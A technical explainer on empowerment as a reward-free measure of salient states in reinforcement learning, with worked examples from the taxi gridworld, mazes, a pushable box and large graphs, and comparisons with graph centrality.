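# Empowerment as a reward-free signal for finding salient states in reinforcement learning

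## What empowerment measures and what makes a state salient

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's choices can determine what it later observes. A state has zero empowerment if nothing the agent does there makes any difference, and three bits if the agent can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes from it.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a general replacement for utility functions, which designers otherwise have to write afresh for every task. The forerunner was "mobility" in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, credited the discovery of mobility with a breakthrough in Othello strategy. They argued that money, social rank among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium matter similarly,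 because each widens the range of things an organism can do next. Their rule of thumb was to keep one's options open, other things being equal.

### States, actions and a missing reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and observing the results. At each time step the agent is in a state s, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action a and arrives in the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step the environment also returns a number called the reward. The agent usually aims for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight.

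Before any reward arrives, this scheme gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another. A robot in an unfamiliar building with no errand yet could still prepare for later errands if it knew which states to notice. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning with several levels of decision, describes a common recipe. The designer or an algorithm chooses notable states as subgoals, which are states worth reaching on the way to a task's goal. The agent then learns one skill per subgoal, using an artificial reward for reaching it. A skill is a policy that the agent selects by an index or vector and follows for several steps. The older literature often calls this an "option" and also specifies where the policy may start and when it stops. Skills can reduce a plan of several hundred single moves to a handful of decisions.

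How well the recipe works depends on its choice of subgoals. A salient state here is one that stands out under a measure computed without reward, such as one where empowerment peaks locally. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) states that empowerment can identify salient states from the dynamics alone. Its first illustration is a taxi gridworld in which the pick-up and drop-off points stand out.

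### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose an agent at a junction has two actions, left and right, which lead to different rooms. Three quantities describe its situation.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a random quantity X: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

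Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). Let X be the agent's action, left or right, and Y the room it ends up in. If the agent goes left half the time, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the room before learning the action and none after, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the agent goes left nine times in ten, the room is easier to predict beforehand, and the mutual information drops to 0.47 bits. If the agent always goes left, the mutual information is zero.

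Channel capacity is the highest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input: C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y). At the junction, capacity is 1 bit, which the agent reaches by choosing each room equally often. Capacity depends on noise but not on the agent's usual choices. If the floor is slippery and one attempt in ten lands the agent in the wrong room, capacity falls to 0.53 bits. If half of all attempts go wrong, capacity is zero, even though the agent still visits both rooms equally often.

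That last case shows how empowerment differs from variety. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) explains that empowerment measures the link between final states and intentional control, and that randomness in the environment does not add to it. For example, an agent watching television static sees a new picture every second but cannot control what appears.

### The n-step definition

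Klyubin and his co-authors treated the agent's actions as the sender of a message and its later observation as the receiver. Let A be a sequence of n actions starting in state s, and let S′ be the state that the agent observes n steps later. The n-step empowerment of s is then

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)].

The term H(S′ | s) is large when the agent can end up in many different states. The term H(S′ | A, s), which is subtracted from it, is the uncertainty about the final state that remains once the action sequence is known. A state therefore has high empowerment when the agent can reach many different states from it and control which one it reaches.

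With deterministic dynamics the formula becomes very simple. Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so H(S′ | A, s) is zero and only H(S′ | s) remains. Entropy is greatest when all possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can arrange this by spreading its choices evenly over the reachable states. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the field, show, the result is

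E(s) = log₂ (number of states reachable in n steps).

Klyubin and colleagues counted 2n² + 2n + 1 cells that an agent can reach in n steps on an unbounded grid, where each step moves it in one of four directions or leaves it in place. For five steps, that makes 61 cells, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. The agent can choose from 3,125 five-step sequences, but this doesn't raise its empowerment further because most of them end in the same cell as another sequence.

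When outcomes are noisy, simply counting them doesn't work, because different action sequences can have overlapping outcomes. The standard tool is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from an even distribution over action sequences, measures how distinctive each sequence's outcomes are, shifts probability towards the more distinctive sequences, and repeats until the estimate settles. Jung and his co-authors describe the result as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states, which is a good way to read any empowerment value. For example, two outcomes that half overlap count as between one and two states.

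The definition also depends on the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, that control contributes nothing to the patient's empowerment. Every empowerment map therefore depends on which variables someone chose as the observation.

The horizon, n, is the number of steps ahead that empowerment covers. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, note that empowerment reflects only the features of the environment that the agent's actions can reach within n steps. A movable object seven steps away does not affect five-step empowerment, but empowerment jumps once the horizon is long enough to include the object. With a very long horizon, the agent can reach so much that states no longer differ in empowerment. In a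 maze of 100 cells, an agent with 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100. Salge and his co-authors call this lack of salient states for an all-powerful agent the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

### Three kinds of salient state

Writers on this subject use "salient", "interesting" and "bottleneck" for at least three different things.

A state is central if the other states are close to it. The usual measure is closeness centrality, which treats states as nodes of a graph and possible transitions as its edges. In a graph with N nodes, the closeness centrality of node v is (N − 1) / Σ d(v, u), where d(v, u) is the length of the shortest path from v to u. It is high when these paths are short on average. The middle of an empty room is central in this sense. So is the middle of the goal for a goalkeeper facing a penalty, an example Jung and his co-authors use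 to illustrate empowerment.

A bottleneck state is one that many paths between regions must pass through, such as a doorway. Betweenness centrality measures how much of a bottleneck a state v is by adding up, over all pairs of other states s and t, the fraction of shortest paths from s to t that pass through v. The middle of an empty room is not a bottleneck, because an agent can easily walk around it. The door of a broom cupboard at the far end of a building is a bottleneck for everything in the cupboard, even though it is not central to the building. *Discovering Temporal Structure* attributes to Şimşek and Barto a variant that weights each pair by the expected reward for travelling between them. Because that variant depends on reward, "betweenness" here means the unweighted version.

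Other states give the agent new abilities. Picking up a key leaves the agent where it was but changes what it can do from then on. Salge and his co-authors open their review with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. The survey classes both the doorway and the key as "bottlenecks". This is correct on a graph whose nodes record both position and possessions, since every path into the locked room includes picking up the key. But the two differ greatly in practice, because the agent leaves the doorway behind as it walks on, whereas it keeps the key and the additional reachable states that come with it.

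Empowerment is not defined as any of these three, and its relation to them changes with the horizon, as a small example shows. Two rooms of 3 × 3 cells are joined by a one-cell doorway, making 19 cells in all, and the agent has the same five actions as before. The doorway has higher closeness than the centre of a room, with an average distance to the other cells of 2.67 steps against 3.11. It also lies on every path between the 81 pairs of cells in opposite rooms.

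| Horizon | Cells reachable from a room's centre | Empowerment | Cells reachable from the doorway | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 steps | 10 | 3.32 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| 3 steps | 11 | 3.46 bits | 15 | 3.91 bits |
| 8 steps | 19 | 4.25 bits | 19 | 4.25 bits |

With a horizon of one or two steps, empowerment is highest at the centre of the room and lower at the doorway, where the agent has less room to move. At three steps it is highest at the doorway, because the agent can spread into both rooms. At eight steps it is equal in every cell. Whether empowerment picks out the doorway therefore depends as much on the horizon as on the measure. The same caution applies to the 2005 maze experiment, in which empowerment was roughly highest where average distances were shortest.

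### Potential and effective empowerment

Channel capacity describes what the agent could do. The agent at the junction has one bit of empowerment even if it always turns left. Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), separated this potential flow of information from the actual flow, which is the amount the agent sends with the controller it has. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the two quantities potential empowerment and effective empowerment.

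Potential empowerment is a property of a state: the most control an agent could exert from it. Effective empowerment is the control that a particular set of behaviours actually exerts from that state. At a junction with a potential empowerment of 1 bit, an agent that goes left nine times in ten has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits. Ji and her co-authors compare the agent to a hiker on a mountain. The hiker raises potential empowerment by climbing to the peak, where many trails begin, and staying there, but exercises effective empowerment by walking down one trail or another.

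Potential empowerment is the maximum of effective empowerment over all available sets of behaviours, so the effective empowerment of any learned set is a lower bound on the potential empowerment of its starting state. This bound is useful because learning algorithms can produce skills in environments too large for exact calculation. A low estimate is ambiguous, though, because the state may offer little control or the agent may have learned poor skills there. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that empowerment at a state is already a maximum and depends only on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, so an agent cannot literally maximise it there. "Empowerment maximisation" usually means training a policy to visit states with high empowerment, to use as much of the available capacity as possible, or both.

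### Fixed action sequences and reactive skills

Papers also differ on what counts as a choice of behaviour. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions from earlier work: the next action, a sequence of actions, or the index of a policy that reacts to the state.

The 2005 definition uses open-loop action sequences, meaning that the agent commits to all n actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results. After one slip on a slippery floor, the sequence "three steps north, then east through the door" ends at a wall, while a skill that steers towards the door corrects for the slip. Salge and his co-authors expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, though they also report that Capdepuy had found an example in which it raises empowerment. With deterministic dynamics and the same fixed horizon, empowerment is the same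 with or without feedback, because the agent already knows where every action leads.

Reaction complicates the measurement. An agent that steps left whenever a lamp turns red shows a tight correlation between its steps and the lamp, without any power over the lamp. Plain mutual information between actions and outcomes would count that correlation as control. Capdepuy's remedy is a different quantity, directed information, which leaves out what flowed from the world into the actions. Ji and colleagues instead measure information from the skill's index, Z, which the agent draws at the start and keeps:

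E(s) = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | s),

where π stands for the whole family of skills. Because the agent picks Z without looking at anything that happens later, any trace of Z in a future state must be the agent's doing.

In this version, the future state S₊ is drawn from the skill's state occupancy, which is the distribution over future states that the skill produces, weighted toward the near future. One can sample from it by running the skill, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, and recording the state where the agent stops. The average run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is two steps for γ = 0.5 and twenty for γ = 0.95. The discount factor γ therefore sets the horizon in place of n.

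### The hypothesis that empowerment helps with many tasks

Salge and his co-authors set out three hypotheses behind research on empowerment. Two concern the behaviour and evolution of living organisms. The third, the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, holds that seeking empowerment without a specific task produces behaviour that is useful for a range of goals. They argue that an agent that does not know what it will have to do next should wait where it can do the most, as a goalkeeper does. They acknowledge an exception when the goal state has low empowerment, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there. They also concede that hypotheses this general may be impossible to test until someone applies them to a particular task.

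The hypothesis concerns where an agent should go and stay, but a subgoal only has to be worth passing through, so picking out subgoals requires less. A peak of empowerment could mark a useful waypoint in a task whose goal lies in a dead end, and a well-connected state could have high empowerment but play no part in any task. Evidence that empowerment finds good subgoals is therefore only weak evidence for the hypothesis, and the reverse is also true. Ji and her co-authors have proved a limited version of the hypothesis for environments with finitely many states, and have given counterexamples outside that version.

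## The taxi gridworld: pick-up and drop-off points found without reward

The claim that empowerment finds good subgoals is easiest to check in a task whose subgoals are known. Jung and colleagues chose the taxi task, a standard test problem in which a taxi picks up a passenger at one square of a grid and drops them off at another. They left out the reward and computed the empowerment of every state. Empowerment rose at the square where the passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the car, at the destination.

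### The task and its 500 states

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, used the taxi to illustrate a method for splitting a task into subtasks. The grid has 5 × 5 squares, four of them labelled R, G, B and Y. The passenger's starting point and destination are each one of these four. The taxi loses 1 point for every action, gains 20 for a delivery, and loses 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. Dietterich divided the task into "Get" (drive to the passenger and pick them up) and "Put" (drive to the destination and drop them off). His method needed a programmer to supply this division, and he hoped that later research would automate most of that work.

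Each state combines the taxi's square (25 possibilities), the passenger's location (the four labelled squares or the car) and the destination (four), which makes 500 states. Researchers usually give a learning algorithm these three parts separately. Jung and colleagues instead numbered the states from 1 to 500, because they wanted to find the salient states without using the task's structure. States 376 to 400, for instance, are the 25 taxi positions with the passenger waiting at Y and bound for G, but the calculation does not treat them as a group. The taxi still observes the passenger's location through the state number. If it could sense only its own position, picking up the passenger would not affect its empowerment.

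The taxi has six actions: north, south, east, west, pick up and drop off. Moves are deterministic in Dietterich's basic version, but here each has a 20% chance of going wrong. According to the slides of a talk that Jung and colleagues prepared in September 2011, the taxi then veers to the left or right. A taxi that runs into a wall stays where it is. Picking up has an effect only at the passenger's square, and dropping off only at the destination. After a delivery, the taxi jumps to the centre of the grid and a new passenger appears with a random start and destination.

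With six actions and a horizon of three steps, the taxi had 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible action sequences in each state. The calculation needed no reward, but it needed a complete model of the environment, with exact transition probabilities for all 500 states. Salge and colleagues therefore describe empowerment as a way to identify preferred states once the local dynamics are known, and as a complement to methods that explore.

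### Where empowerment rises

The shading on the published maps ranges from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or 2.24 to 3.97 bits. Raising e to the value in nats gives the effective number of successor states, which ranges from about 4.7 to 15.6. If all 216 sequences had led to distinct outcomes, the value would have been 5.38 nats. The taxi's values are much lower because it slips, runs into walls and can reach the same square by many routes.

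Jung and colleagues note that empowerment is generally high near the centre and low in the corners, because a taxi in a corner has fewer places to go. A waiting passenger also raises the empowerment of the passenger's square and of squares up to two steps away. Once the passenger is in the car, empowerment rises in the same way at and around the destination. They explain that the taxi can now affect the environment in ways it could not before.

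The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified grid with no slipping and no interior walls, because empowerment there is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The table gives that number for a horizon of three steps when the labelled square is a corner.

| Situation | The corner | Next square along the wall | Diagonal neighbour | Centre of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do in the corner | 10 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
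| Passenger waiting in the corner | 16 | 16 | 18 | 21 |
| Corner is the destination, and delivery moves the taxi to the centre | 23 | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| Corner is the destination, and delivery ends the episode | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |

A taxi in the corner can reach 10 squares within three moves. If a passenger is waiting in that corner, the taxi can instead spend its first step on the pick-up and then reach any of the 6 squares within two moves. This adds 6 states, because being on a square with the passenger in the car is a different state from being there without one. From the next square along the wall, the taxi has one step left after driving to the corner and picking up the passenger, which adds 3 states. From the diagonal neighbour, the pick-up uses the last step and adds 1 state. From three moves away, the taxi has no step left for the pick-up, so the rise on the maps ends two steps from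 the corner.

Dropping the passenger off adds more, because the taxi then jumps to the centre with two steps left and can reach 13 squares. Jung and colleagues also attribute the larger rise at destinations to this jump. The next passenger's start and destination are random, so they make the outcomes more varied without giving the taxi more control over them. The corner's total of 23 is the highest in the grid.

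The last row of the table shows that the destination stands out in this experiment largely because of the rule for restarting the taxi. If a delivery only ended the episode, dropping the passenger off would add a single outcome, and the destination would hardly differ from any other corner. In Dietterich's version, a delivery does end the episode, and the next one begins in a random square. The rise at the pick-up point does not depend on the restart rule.

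The pick-up point has a different weakness. In the simplified grid, the passenger raises the number of states reachable from the corner from 10 to 16, but the diagonal neighbour and the centre still score higher, so the corner is not a local peak. Slipping should narrow the gap, because it adds uncertainty about the taxi's position but not about whether the passenger is in the car. Even so, an agent that looks for peaks could miss the pick-up point, because the passenger can raise a square's score without raising it above its neighbours' scores.

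### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

For the real grid, where moves can slip, Jung and colleagues used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Its input for a state s is the distribution p(s′ | s, a) over final states for every action sequence a. One computes this from the single-step probabilities by summing the probabilities of all routes through intermediate states. The algorithm then follows these steps.

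1. Give each of the N sequences the same probability, p₀(a) = 1/N.
2. Work out how likely each final state is under the current probabilities: q(s′) = Σ pₖ(a) p(s′ | s, a), summed over all sequences a.
3. Measure how distinctive each sequence is, by comparing its own outcomes with that average: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) ln [p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′)], summed over all final states s′.
4. Take the average distinctiveness, Σ pₖ(a) d(a), as the current estimate of empowerment. Stop if it has changed by less than a chosen tolerance since the last round.
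5. Otherwise multiply each probability by the exponential of the sequence's distinctiveness and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one: pₖ₊₁(a) = pₖ(a) exp(d(a)) / z, where z is the sum of all the products. Return to step 2.

The first estimate is the mutual information for a uniform choice of sequences. Later rounds raise it towards the channel capacity.

In an example from the same paper, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. At first each action has probability 0.01, so state 1 has probability 0.99 and state 2 has probability 0.01. Each action that leads to state 1 has a distinctiveness of ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, and the action that leads to state 2 has ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats. The average over all 100 actions is about 0.06 nats, which suggests that the agent has almost no control.

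The update multiplies the rare action's probability of 0.01 by 100, giving 1, and the updated values for the 99 common actions also sum to 1. After rescaling, the rare action has probability 0.5 and the others share the remaining 0.5. The new average is ln 2, about 0.69 nats or exactly one bit, which is the correct value for an agent with two distinct choices. One round is enough here, but noisy dynamics take more.

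The number of rounds is rarely a problem for the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm. Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, recalls that the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as log(m)/t, where m is the number of inputs. He proved that the number of rounds needed to get within a small fixed error ε of the capacity grows only with log(log(m)/ε). Each round takes on the order of m × n operations, where n is the number of outputs.

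The inputs here are action sequences, and their number grows exponentially with the horizon, from 216 for three steps to 7,776 for five and about 60 million for ten. In the version that Jung and colleagues built for continuous states, each round compares the sampled outcomes of every sequence with the distributions of all the others. The computation therefore grows with the square of the number of sequences. At five steps, each round involves about 60 million pairs, times the number of samples, for every state.

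### Why a uniform choice of actions is not enough

Given this cost, it is tempting to skip the updates and use the mutual information for a uniform choice of actions. Jung and colleagues constructed a second example to show what goes wrong. It has three states and two actions, A and D:

- In state 1, action A keeps the agent in state 1 with probability 0.9 and moves it to state 2 with probability 0.1. Action D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2.
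- In state 2, action A keeps the agent there and action D moves it to state 3.
- In state 3, both actions keep the agent there for good.

The table gives the effective number of successor states for each horizon, first for a uniform choice of action sequences and then for the best choice, which is the one empowerment uses.

| Horizon | State 1, uniform | State 1, best | State 2, uniform | State 2, best |
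|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.70 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 steps | 1.93 | 2.17 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 3 steps | 1.81 | 2.10 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| 4 steps | 1.58 | 2.05 | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| 5 steps | 1.38 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

State 3 scores 1 throughout, which means zero empowerment.

In state 2, the agent can stay by repeating A or fall into state 3 by playing D at any point, so it has one bit of control at every horizon. But only one of the 32 five-step sequences, AAAAA, keeps it in state 2. If the agent chooses uniformly among the sequences, it ends up in state 3 in 31 cases out of 32, and the effective number of successors drops to 1.14, close to that of the dead end. The best distribution gives AAAAA half of the probability and divides the other half among the remaining 31 sequences, so the effective number stays at 2.

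State 1's value is slightly above 2 at a horizon of two steps because the agent can reach three partly separable outcomes from there. The action sequence AA leaves the agent in state 1 with probability 0.81, DA takes it to state 2 with probability 0.8, and DD always takes it to state 3.

In the taxi grid, many of the 216 action sequences also lead to the same outcome, because picking up and dropping off do nothing in most squares. In the version without slipping, if the taxi is two squares along the wall from a passenger in the corner, exactly one sequence ends with the passenger in the car. Choosing sequences uniformly would give that one a probability of 1 in 216. Empowerment gives its outcome the same weight as any other reachable outcome, which helps reveal the pick-up point from two steps away.

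### How well the maps match the subgoals

Jung and colleagues state that the squares that stand out are exactly the subgoals of the transport task. These squares match the subtasks Dietterich defined by hand, with one square for Get and one for Put. They also emerge in the right order, because the destination's empowerment rises only after the pick-up.

The evidence is visual, however. The 500 states form 20 maps of 25 squares, one for each combination of passenger location and destination, and the paper prints four of them. The talk's slides bring the total to nine, covering every pick-up point and destination at least once. Neither source sets a threshold for how high a state must score to count as salient, or counts how many states with no role in the task score just as high. The central squares would be a problem for any such threshold because they have high empowerment on every map,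 although no passenger ever waits there.

A human reader can easily discount the centre by noticing which squares look darker than usual. A program could do the same by comparing each square with its average over all 20 maps, but it would need to know which of the 500 numbers refer to the same square. The flat numbering does not include this information. The maps also depend on it, because their makers arranged the numbered states by position before looking for patterns.

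No agent used the salient states. Jung and colleagues expect that an agent that always took the action leading to the state with the highest empowerment would explore the grid far more sensibly than one moving at random. In their slides, they suggest that choosing actions this way would nearly solve the task. They also list creating subgoals for planning and learning as a possible application, and leave "How can we benefit from empowerment?" as an open question.

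A taxi that strictly followed the suggested greedy choice would wait next to the passenger and never pick them up. Before the pick-up, the taxi can drive away empty or take the passenger along, and its empowerment counts both possibilities. After the pick-up, the passenger has to stay in the car until the destination, so the taxi can no longer drive away empty. In the simplified grid, the pick-up reduces the number of reachable states from 16 to 10, provided that the destination is more than two moves away. Slipping changes the numbers, but the pick-up still lowers empowerment, because the empty taxi can make all the same moves as the full one and can also pick up the passenger. By the same count, the greedy taxi would also put off the delivery, which reduces its reachable states from 23 to 21.

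The objection matters less for subgoals, which only have to be worth passing through. A learner rewarded for deliveries could still benefit from a ready-made skill for driving to the passenger's square, and would soon discover that picking up the passenger helps it earn the reward. The taxi experiment did not test whether such a learner would learn faster with these skills than without them.

Ji and colleagues similarly object that the paper raises the possibility that empowerment finds "gateway" states but does not explicitly test or quantify it. They built their own 5 × 5 gridworld, parts of which the agent can't enter without a key. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway and can pick up or put down the key at the top. They estimated potential empowerment with a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to an average look-ahead of 100 steps, and then trained the agent with this estimate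 of empowerment as its only reward.

The agent walked to the key, picked it up and went to the centre of the grid. Unlike in the taxi task, picking something up leads to higher empowerment, because the key opens new squares and the agent can still put it back. Unlike greedy choice, the training also counted the discounted sum of empowerment over all later steps, so the agent could pass through states with lower empowerment to reach states with more. The result shows that empowerment can lead an agent to find a useful tool and use it. But the key opened most of the reachable area, and the experiment included no further task.

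### Gateway states and the horizon

In their discussion, Jung and colleagues define gateways as locations that give access to regions of the state space that the agent cannot enter from most other states. The taxi grid is their prime example. Each of its 20 maps is a separate region that the taxi cannot leave just by driving. The only way from "passenger waiting at Y, bound for G" to "passenger in the car, bound for G" is to pick the passenger up at Y, which is one square out of 25. Such a gateway is a bottleneck in the graph of all 500 states, although Y is an out-of-the-way corner on the street map. Ji and colleagues later formally related bottlenecks and empowerment more generally.

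The authors contrast gateways with the pendulum, bicycle and acrobot, which occupy the rest of their paper. Empowerment changes smoothly from state to state in those systems, so an agent can follow its slope towards good states from far away, even with a short horizon. The authors write that gateways are irregular, and that empowerment will typically detect them only if they lie within the action horizon. None of the control experiments contains a gateway, so the taxi maps are the paper's only evidence on them.

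The three-step limit matters more for a moving agent than for someone computing a map in advance. A calculation over all 500 states evaluates every gateway from its own square, so three steps are enough. But an agent in the centre of the grid that computes empowerment only for the squares around it cannot detect a passenger in the corner, because reaching the corner takes four moves and the pick-up takes a fifth. All the differences it can measure within three steps point back towards the centre.

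A longer horizon would bring the corner within range, but five steps would require considering 7,776 action sequences instead of 216 for three. Jung and colleagues mention methods that discard redundant sequences and had extended the horizon more than tenfold in discrete environments with a similar amount of computation. But if the horizon is long enough for the taxi to pick the passenger up from anywhere and still drive to any square, the passenger's square no longer stands out.

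## Mazes, a pushable box and large networks: empowerment compared with graph centrality

Jung and colleagues left readers to judge by eye whether empowerment matched the taxi's subgoals. An older series of experiments compared empowerment, state by state, first with walking distances in a maze and later with closeness centrality in graphs of about 400,000 states.

### Average distance in a maze

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues built a maze of 10 × 10 cells with walls between some of them. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and it observes its own position. The maze has no noise, so n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach within n steps.

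| Horizon | Least empowered cell | Most empowered cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits (2 cells) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) |

One-step empowerment reflects only the walls around the agent's own cell. Salge and colleagues note in their review that an agent locked in a room with walls one step away could score as high as one in an open field. With several steps, the empowerment map begins to resemble a map of each cell's average distance to the others. Klyubin and colleagues plotted 10-step empowerment against this distance and described the two as "roughly anti-correlated", but gave no correlation coefficient.

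Some agreement follows from the definitions. Let N be the number of cells and Rₙ(v) the number within n steps of cell v, counting v itself. Then

Σ d(v, u) = Σ [N − Rₙ(v)],

where the left side adds up the distances from v to every cell u and the right side runs over all horizons n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A cell at distance 3 is out of reach at horizons 0, 1 and 2, so the right side counts it three times. In a row of four cells, for example, the end cell has 3, 2 and 1 cells out of reach at the first three horizons, which adds up to 6, the same as its distances 1 + 2 + 3. Average distance therefore combines the counts for every horizon, while n-step empowerment is the logarithm of a single count. The experiments can only show how well one short horizon stands in for all the others.

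The two measures also differ when the maze contains a danger, such as a predator. If the predator kills the agent, all actions have the same effect from then on, so empowerment falls to zero. Average distance would not change.

### A box that the agent can push

In the other 2005 experiment, Klyubin and his co-authors placed a single box on an unbounded grid. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could observe the box's position, and computed 5-step empowerment around the box. More than five cells from the box, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits, its value on an open grid.

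A fixed box lowered empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at the lowest point, because it blocked some routes, whether or not the agent could observe it. When the agent could push the box but not observe it, empowerment was the same at every position. When the agent could both push and observe the box, empowerment increased closer to the box and peaked at 7.79 bits, or 221 distinct combinations of agent and box positions.

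That peak occurs where the agent starts on top of the box. From there it can leave the box alone and end on any of 61 cells, or step off and push the box, which adds 160 combinations. Once it steps off, it can never get back on top, so the peak is useless as a subgoal. The agent can reach the four cells next to the box, and the same count gives each of them 179 combinations, or 7.48 bits.

### The box world as a graph of 419,121 states

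In *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv asked why empowerment seemed to work in such different settings. They suspected that a local measurement could reflect the global structure of a world, which they measured by closeness centrality. Calculating a state's closeness centrality requires its distances to all other states, whereas calculating its n-step empowerment requires only the states within n steps.

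They turned the box world into a directed graph in which each node represents the positions of the agent and the box, and each edge is an action. Computing closeness requires a finite graph, so they started the agent on top of the box and followed every possible sequence of 30 actions, which produced 419,121 nodes. They then computed empowerment at horizons of 3, 5 and 7 steps for the states where the box had not moved. The values on their published map range from 5.92 to 7.79 bits, practically the same range as in 2005.

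Limiting an infinite world to a finite graph could itself produce the agreement between empowerment and closeness, because a graph that grows outward from the box has the box at its centre. When the calculation was repeated with graphs of 20 and 25 steps, the two sets of closeness values were almost linearly related. In his doctoral thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, Anthony (2017) also grew graphs from two starting positions away from the box. The closeness values shifted, but the pattern stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the cut-off explains the agreement, although both starting positions were within seven steps of the box.

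At each horizon, the scatter plots are flat for states where the box is out of reach, because empowerment is constant there while closeness still varies. Once the box is within reach, both rise as the agent gets nearer to it.

Anthony and colleagues call the correlation very strong but give no coefficient. A single coefficient would be hard to interpret, because 7-step empowerment can differ from its open-field value on at most 113 of the 1,861 cells where the agent can stand within 30 steps of the box. For 3-step empowerment, the limit is 25 cells. The claim of a strong correlation therefore applies only to a small neighbourhood of the box. Elsewhere in the graph, empowerment gives no information about closeness.

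### A network of 400,000 nodes

The second test used a scale-free network, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Social networks and the World Wide Web have roughly this form, and the authors hoped it would mimic the structure of real tasks. They began with three connected nodes and added others one at a time. Each new node was linked to three existing ones, and nodes that already had many links were more likely to be chosen. They stopped at 400,000 nodes and computed empowerment for horizons of 2 to 7 steps.

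Two-step empowerment followed closeness well among the most central nodes, and three-step empowerment followed it better. The agreement weakened at longer horizons. Paths in such a network are short, so an agent can get from almost any node to almost any other within a few steps, and empowerment approaches its ceiling of log₂ 400,000, or 18.6 bits. The central nodes reach this ceiling first, so their empowerment values are the first to become indistinguishable.

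The authors concede that agreement between empowerment and centrality is perhaps unsurprising in a scale-free network. A node next to a hub can reach many others in two or three steps, and the hub also shortens the node's paths to the rest of the network. The network has no rooms, objects or tasks, so the test provides little evidence about subgoals.

### Blindness, boredom and the choice of horizon

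Anthony later named both failures, calling the flat part of the plots for the pushable box "blindness" and the ceiling in the network "boredom", another name for the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". More computing power can remove the blindness but leads to boredom.

The 2008 paper proposes that an agent in an unknown world start with the smallest n and increase it one step at a time until it can observe some freedom to act, or else explore at random. The paper also suggests that each world has an n that balances the two failures.

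The rule can stop at the first differences that appear, which is a weakness when the aim is to find subgoals. In the two-room example, it would stop at one step, too early to pick out the doorway. Anthony's thesis is more pessimistic than the paper. It describes finding the perfect horizon as probably intractable in many environments, and that horizon as unlikely to be the same for every state in an environment.

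Empowerment may not correlate with closeness even when the horizon is well chosen. Anthony describes a grid with dozens of evenly spaced boxes. If the agent could reach only one box within its horizon, empowerment would peak equally at each box, whereas closeness would be highest in the middle of the group. He treats this as a breakdown of the correlation. For subgoals, however, the many peaks might be more useful than the centre, since a task could involve any of the boxes.

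Salge and colleagues concluded in 2013 that nobody had even a partial description of the worlds in which empowerment reflects global properties. They suspected that such a world needs similar rules throughout, because an agent cannot learn about a remote region from its own surroundings if that region works differently. Ji and colleagues have since proved a formal link between empowerment and centrality, though they use a kind of centrality defined on distributions over future states.

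### Would a local centrality have done as well?

Anthony and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had compared a local measure with a global one. They expected that a version of centrality restricted to part of the graph would have correlated similarly with closeness. They replied that this version would still share the limits of graph measures, which need a deterministic world that a graph can represent completely. Empowerment also covers noisy and changing worlds, and they used centrality only as a "sanity check".

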